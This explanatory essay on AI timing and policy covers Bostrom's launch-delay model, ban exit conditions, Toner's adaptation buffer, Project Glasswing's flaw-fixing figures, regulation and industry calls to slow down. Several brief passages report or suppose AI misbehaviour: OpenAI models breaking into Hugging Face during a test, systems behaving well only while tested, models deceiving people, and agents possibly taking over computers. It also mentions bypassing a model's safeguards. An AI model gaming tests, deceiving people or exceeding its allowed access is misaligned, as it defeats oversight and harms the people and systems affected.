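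In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban." He compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, leaders may decide to wait a little longer. Even if one generation of leaders sincerely plans to launch in 30 years, the next may have its own reasons for delay. Competition would normally prevent this, but a strict worldwide ban would remove it. Bostrom is more comfortable with a leading developer pausing for safety work while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

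### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom thinks supporters of a ban underestimate the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he believes superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives people more expected years than never launching if:

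(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Here x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The condition holds whenever x is below about 97 percent.

Waiting may be better still, because safety research could reduce the risk. If the risk falls by the same percentage each year, the best delay in years is:

t = ln(p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)) ÷ r

The current risk is p. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). The speed of safety progress is r, which equals −ln(1 − the yearly fall in risk). If t is zero or less, the model recommends launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

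| Risk today | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None | 7 months |
| 20 percent | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so the best choice in the model is to launch despite a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait only until the risk reaches about 19 percent. Few governments would publicly justify lifting a ban by saying the risk had fallen to 19 percent.

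The short delays depend heavily on the assumption that success would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only from 40 years to 60, the wait would be almost 11 years instead of 8 months, given a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. These mostly lengthen the delays, but not dramatically.

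In Bostrom's more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can study it and use it to help with the research. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." But the speedup is his assumption, and the plan requires developers to keep a potentially fatal system under control while they study it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because they doubt that anyone could control such a system.

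The model leaves out everyone who might be born later. Bostrom notes that, according to his own 2003 work, even very long delays that reduce the risk of extinction can be best if future generations count. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of the paper, he says that considering only existing people may be part of the correct view, but he would not argue that it is the whole of it. A critic there says the paper has almost no relevance to policy but expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

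### The fear that a ban would end too soon

Supporters of a ban have more reason to worry that it would be lifted too early than too late. A company that could earn billions from a better model would lobby against the ban from its first day. In an early September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill's sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrew its safeguards, and complain that none had taken meaningful steps to honour this.

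Elections could also end a ban. A later Congress could repeal it, or a new president could stop enforcing it, as the Trump administration did with Biden's controls on model weights. An expiry date makes a ban easier to end, because opponents only have to block its renewal. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, ten years after it began.

Under MIRI's agreement, other members could use the 12 months' notice to make sure a departing country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the country would have to cooperate. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

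### What evidence would be enough, and who would judge it

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific consensus but does not specify how to measure it. A survey would need a list of experts, and many of the best qualified would have worked for the companies that wanted the ban lifted. A long ban might also leave fewer people with recent experience of frontier models.

MIRI's request for a record of success has a similar problem. The ban would prevent anyone from building very powerful systems, where the hardest problems may first appear. Success with weaker systems would be encouraging, but somebody would still have to judge whether the methods would work on stronger ones. The monitored international project could reduce this uncertainty by making its systems more capable gradually, though every increase would carry some risk.

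Tests can rule out very dangerous systems more easily than they can show that a system is safe. In one version of his model, Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. If its risk did not change, it would pass three tests in a row 51 percent of the time. A system with a 10 percent risk would do so 73 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk less than 1 percent of the time. Three passes would be good evidence against an 80 percent risk, but would barely help distinguish a 20 percent risk from a 10 percent risk. Real tests could be less informative, because a system that recognised them might behave well only until its release.

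It therefore makes sense for an exit condition to state how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show it. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale for judging techniques that bypass safeguards. It would score how much new ability a technique gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could help decide whether to restore a particular model, but it would not settle whether superintelligence would remain under human control.

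In June, the Commerce Department judged the evidence, and its own center, CAISI, did the testing. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that companies need a predictable process with known standards. In MIRI's plan, an international technical body would test new models, but the details would stay secret by default. Secrecy might stop dangerous methods from spreading, but the public could hardly give informed consent to lifting the ban without seeing the evidence. Independent scientists, chosen by neither the companies nor the officials running the ban, could review the secret results and publish their conclusions.

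### Restarting in steps

A government could raise the limit on training gradually to avoid much of the jump in ability that a sudden restart might cause. Officials could triple the limit six times to get from MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Tripling it every six months would take about three years and leave time to test the new models after each step. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, each step would have the effect of about a fivefold increase in computing, so officials might need smaller steps.

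A gradual restart requires the inspectors to stay after the ban starts to loosen. Otherwise, a developer could skip several steps without anyone noticing. Officials must also be willing to halt or reverse the restart when a test fails, even if companies have already spent heavily on the next step.

Governments could also lift a ban on different activities at different times. The moratorium on recombinant DNA gave way to guidelines that were stricter for riskier experiments. With AI, a government might first allow training at monitored sites, then let selected organisations use the resulting models, as happened with Mythos 5, and only later let companies offer them to everyone. Permission to publish weights should come last because nobody could recall them, whereas the government could withdraw a hosted model within hours if something went wrong.

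## Has early contact with AI given society time to adapt?

People who want society to have early contact with powerful AI predict that this will help it adapt. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so we now have four years of evidence to test that prediction.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as limiting the damage from AI systems once people have them, rather than changing what the systems can do. Society can adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the harm. Suppose criminals rob bank customers with software that imitates voices. Even if the software stays the same, heavier penalties might deter some of them, banks could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and the law could make banks refund the victims.

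### How an adaptation buffer works

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that governments can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for long as copying it gets cheaper. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium to build. At first inspectors could watch a few large plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

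She would rather make good use of the adaptation buffer. In her account, it begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when the attackers can do it. In software security, defenders succeed if:

time to find the flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes < length of the buffer

The buffer starts earlier when forecasts improve and ends later when companies keep their newest models private. Toner therefore supports short, targeted restrictions, but she opposes trying to keep AI scarce indefinitely. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two before anyone publishes a new ability.

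Toner does not promise that this will work. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive within a few years. She is less hopeful about AI that escapes human control, because society has a lot of experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

### What early access to Claude Mythos Preview achieved

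In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had anything similar. This effort, called Project Glasswing, is the closest thing so far to a deliberate test of Toner's idea.

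Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. By July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

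Much of the world's software also relies on open-source code, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security experts checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so maintainers had time to deal with any one flaw, but they received more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

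The backlog kept growing anyway. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings by early November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

The 0.6 percent repair rate probably makes the project look worse than it was. The count appears to cover Anthropic's scanning of open-source code, not the partners' work on their own products. It includes duplicates and unverified findings, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. CNA reports that the open-source scanning had produced about 5,500 verified flaws by October. The 217 fixes would be about 4 percent of those, which is still very low.

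Companies that could repair their own code did much better. In May, Anthropic released a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available. Within three weeks, its business customers had used the model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. More staff for open-source projects might therefore have helped more than a longer period of restricted access. The result also supports the claim that defenders benefit when capable models are widely available.

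The head start was short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that turned out to be imperfect. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. So a second company had models with roughly comparable hacking skills about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks, a similar model could have become available for anyone to download between August and November. This estimate is based on the usual gap rather than a test of a particular open model.

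By the formula, Mozilla finished well before the buffer ended, but many volunteers did not. Users also have to install each fix before it protects them. The number of attacks the project prevented is harder to estimate. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mentions a spate of recent hacks in which attackers used, or may have used, AI, but gives no figures.

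### What governments have done

Governments have responded mainly with rules for AI developers and for businesses that use AI:

| Measure | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission can investigate and fine developers | Since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | From January 2027 |
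| Illinois audit law | AI developers must undergo audits | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Developers and users must control risks in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Signed in September 2026, but voluntary |

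Early contact with AI probably contributed to the European rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators worked out many of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT made such models famous. But the Commission could not enforce those rules until three years and eight months after ChatGPT came out.

The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months in some areas and a year in others. These duties mostly concern ordinary uses of AI, so the postponement is weak evidence about Europe's readiness for superintelligence. It still counts somewhat against the early-contact argument, because governments have had the most time to get used to ordinary uses.

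Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that US states have led on AI regulation. Politicians in Washington still disagree on whether a federal law should stop states from making their own rules. Amodei wants a federal minimum that most state laws could exceed. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obey the new rules.

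The White House accord covered companies sooner than any state law could have bound them, but they can ignore it without breaking the law. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His own company, Anthropic, had weakened one of its commitments in February 2026 by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic still delayed a training run for safety reasons in November, but outsiders now have less assurance that it will be cautious.

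The hacking incidents of July 2026 produced a much faster reaction. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for ways to slow development, and two months later Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. This is some evidence that people respond more to real events than to predictions. But the incidents have not yet led to a federal law.

### Comparing the speeds

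Illinois passed its audit law about as quickly as legislatures usually act, and there are 18 months between the signing and the first audits. AI could change a great deal in that time. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Eighteen months would then allow 4.5 doublings:

2^(18 ÷ 4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If a model could complete two-day tasks half the time when the governor signed the law, its successors would be able to complete nine-week tasks when the audits began.

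This figure is very uncertain because small differences in the doubling time compound. METR's earlier estimate of seven months would mean about a 6-fold increase over the same period, while three months would mean a 64-fold increase. METR also considers its current tests unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody has good measurements for the range in question. Progress might slow if chips or data ran short, or speed up as AI did more of the research.

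The length of the tasks a model can complete is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous it is. The tests use well-specified tasks and count a model as capable if it succeeds half the time, which would be unacceptable in most jobs. And a law about audits goes out of date more slowly than a law about one model, because auditors in 2028 will examine whatever the companies are building then. But by waiting, Illinois goes without any official check on the models that companies build in the meantime.

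### Why the companies now want more time

Some of the people building AI have concluded that society is not keeping up. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." By 29 July it had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want the ability to slow down rather than an actual pause. The Decoder reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

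In a 2023 essay, Sam Altman presented early AGI as a way to give people more time. On the day that *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported on the letter, he said in an interview that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, so that companies could improve their methods for controlling them and the public could debate how to use them. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done far more damage if they had been more capable. Within six to twelve months, he wrote, a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

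He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have. Companies and governments in democracies would agree on limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express reports that he also wanted companies to set standards together immediately because "passing laws can take time." According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times dismissed the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

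On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation, including a requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical employees have already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.

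These measures would gain much less than a year. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Median delay before AI can fully automate AI research |
|---|---|
| A required wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| A voluntary wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks |
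| One six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days |

The first estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement in the models. The last estimate is small because researchers keep improving their methods while the training run waits, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. All the figures are very uncertain, but even if the true effect of the required wait were three times the estimate, it would gain only half of the shorter period that Amodei wants.

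Competition with China would make a longer slowdown harder. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America alone slowed down enough to gain two years, it would probably lose its lead. Amodei hopes to extend the lead with stricter export controls. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary and probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

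OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says had a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman now wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and society could relax those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve.

### Was early contact worth it?

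These calls for a slowdown don't prove that the early-contact argument has failed, even if they suggest that people have adapted more slowly than its supporters hoped and need more time. Supporters also expected developers to slow down once serious dangers appeared in real systems, and Amodei says that is what changed his mind. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can learn more by studying them.

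This argument supports the timing of Amodei's proposal better than it supports early contact. If safety researchers could learn little about control from the models of 2023, they gained little from having them so soon. The main benefit of early contact would then have been to alert the public and governments, but most of the rules governments have produced took effect in 2026 or later. ChatGPT's success also attracted competitors, which made the slowdown Amodei now wants harder to arrange.

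Developers could probably have learned many of the same lessons with slower releases. OpenAI's models, including one it had not released, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic discovered how good Mythos Preview was at hacking before giving it to anyone outside the company. In both cases, people learned of the danger because a company built a model and told others what had happened. Glasswing showed that a developer can give defenders a dangerous model without offering it to everyone. With slower releases, developers would have needed to tell the public more, since outsiders cannot prepare for a model they don't know about.

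Some lessons can only be learned from a wide release. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, after Anthropic's own testing had missed or underestimated it. But a company can learn from a wide release and still wait longer before the next one. If companies had waited an extra six months before releasing each successor, users would have had more time to find flaws in the existing model, and maintainers would have had more time to fix their code.

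Slower releases would not have helped much without slower training, and if only one company had slowed its training, a rival could have overtaken it. We can't observe what would have happened if the whole industry had moved more slowly after 2022. The Glasswing figures suggest that extra time has limited use without people to do the work, since open-source maintainers fell further behind every month of the head start.
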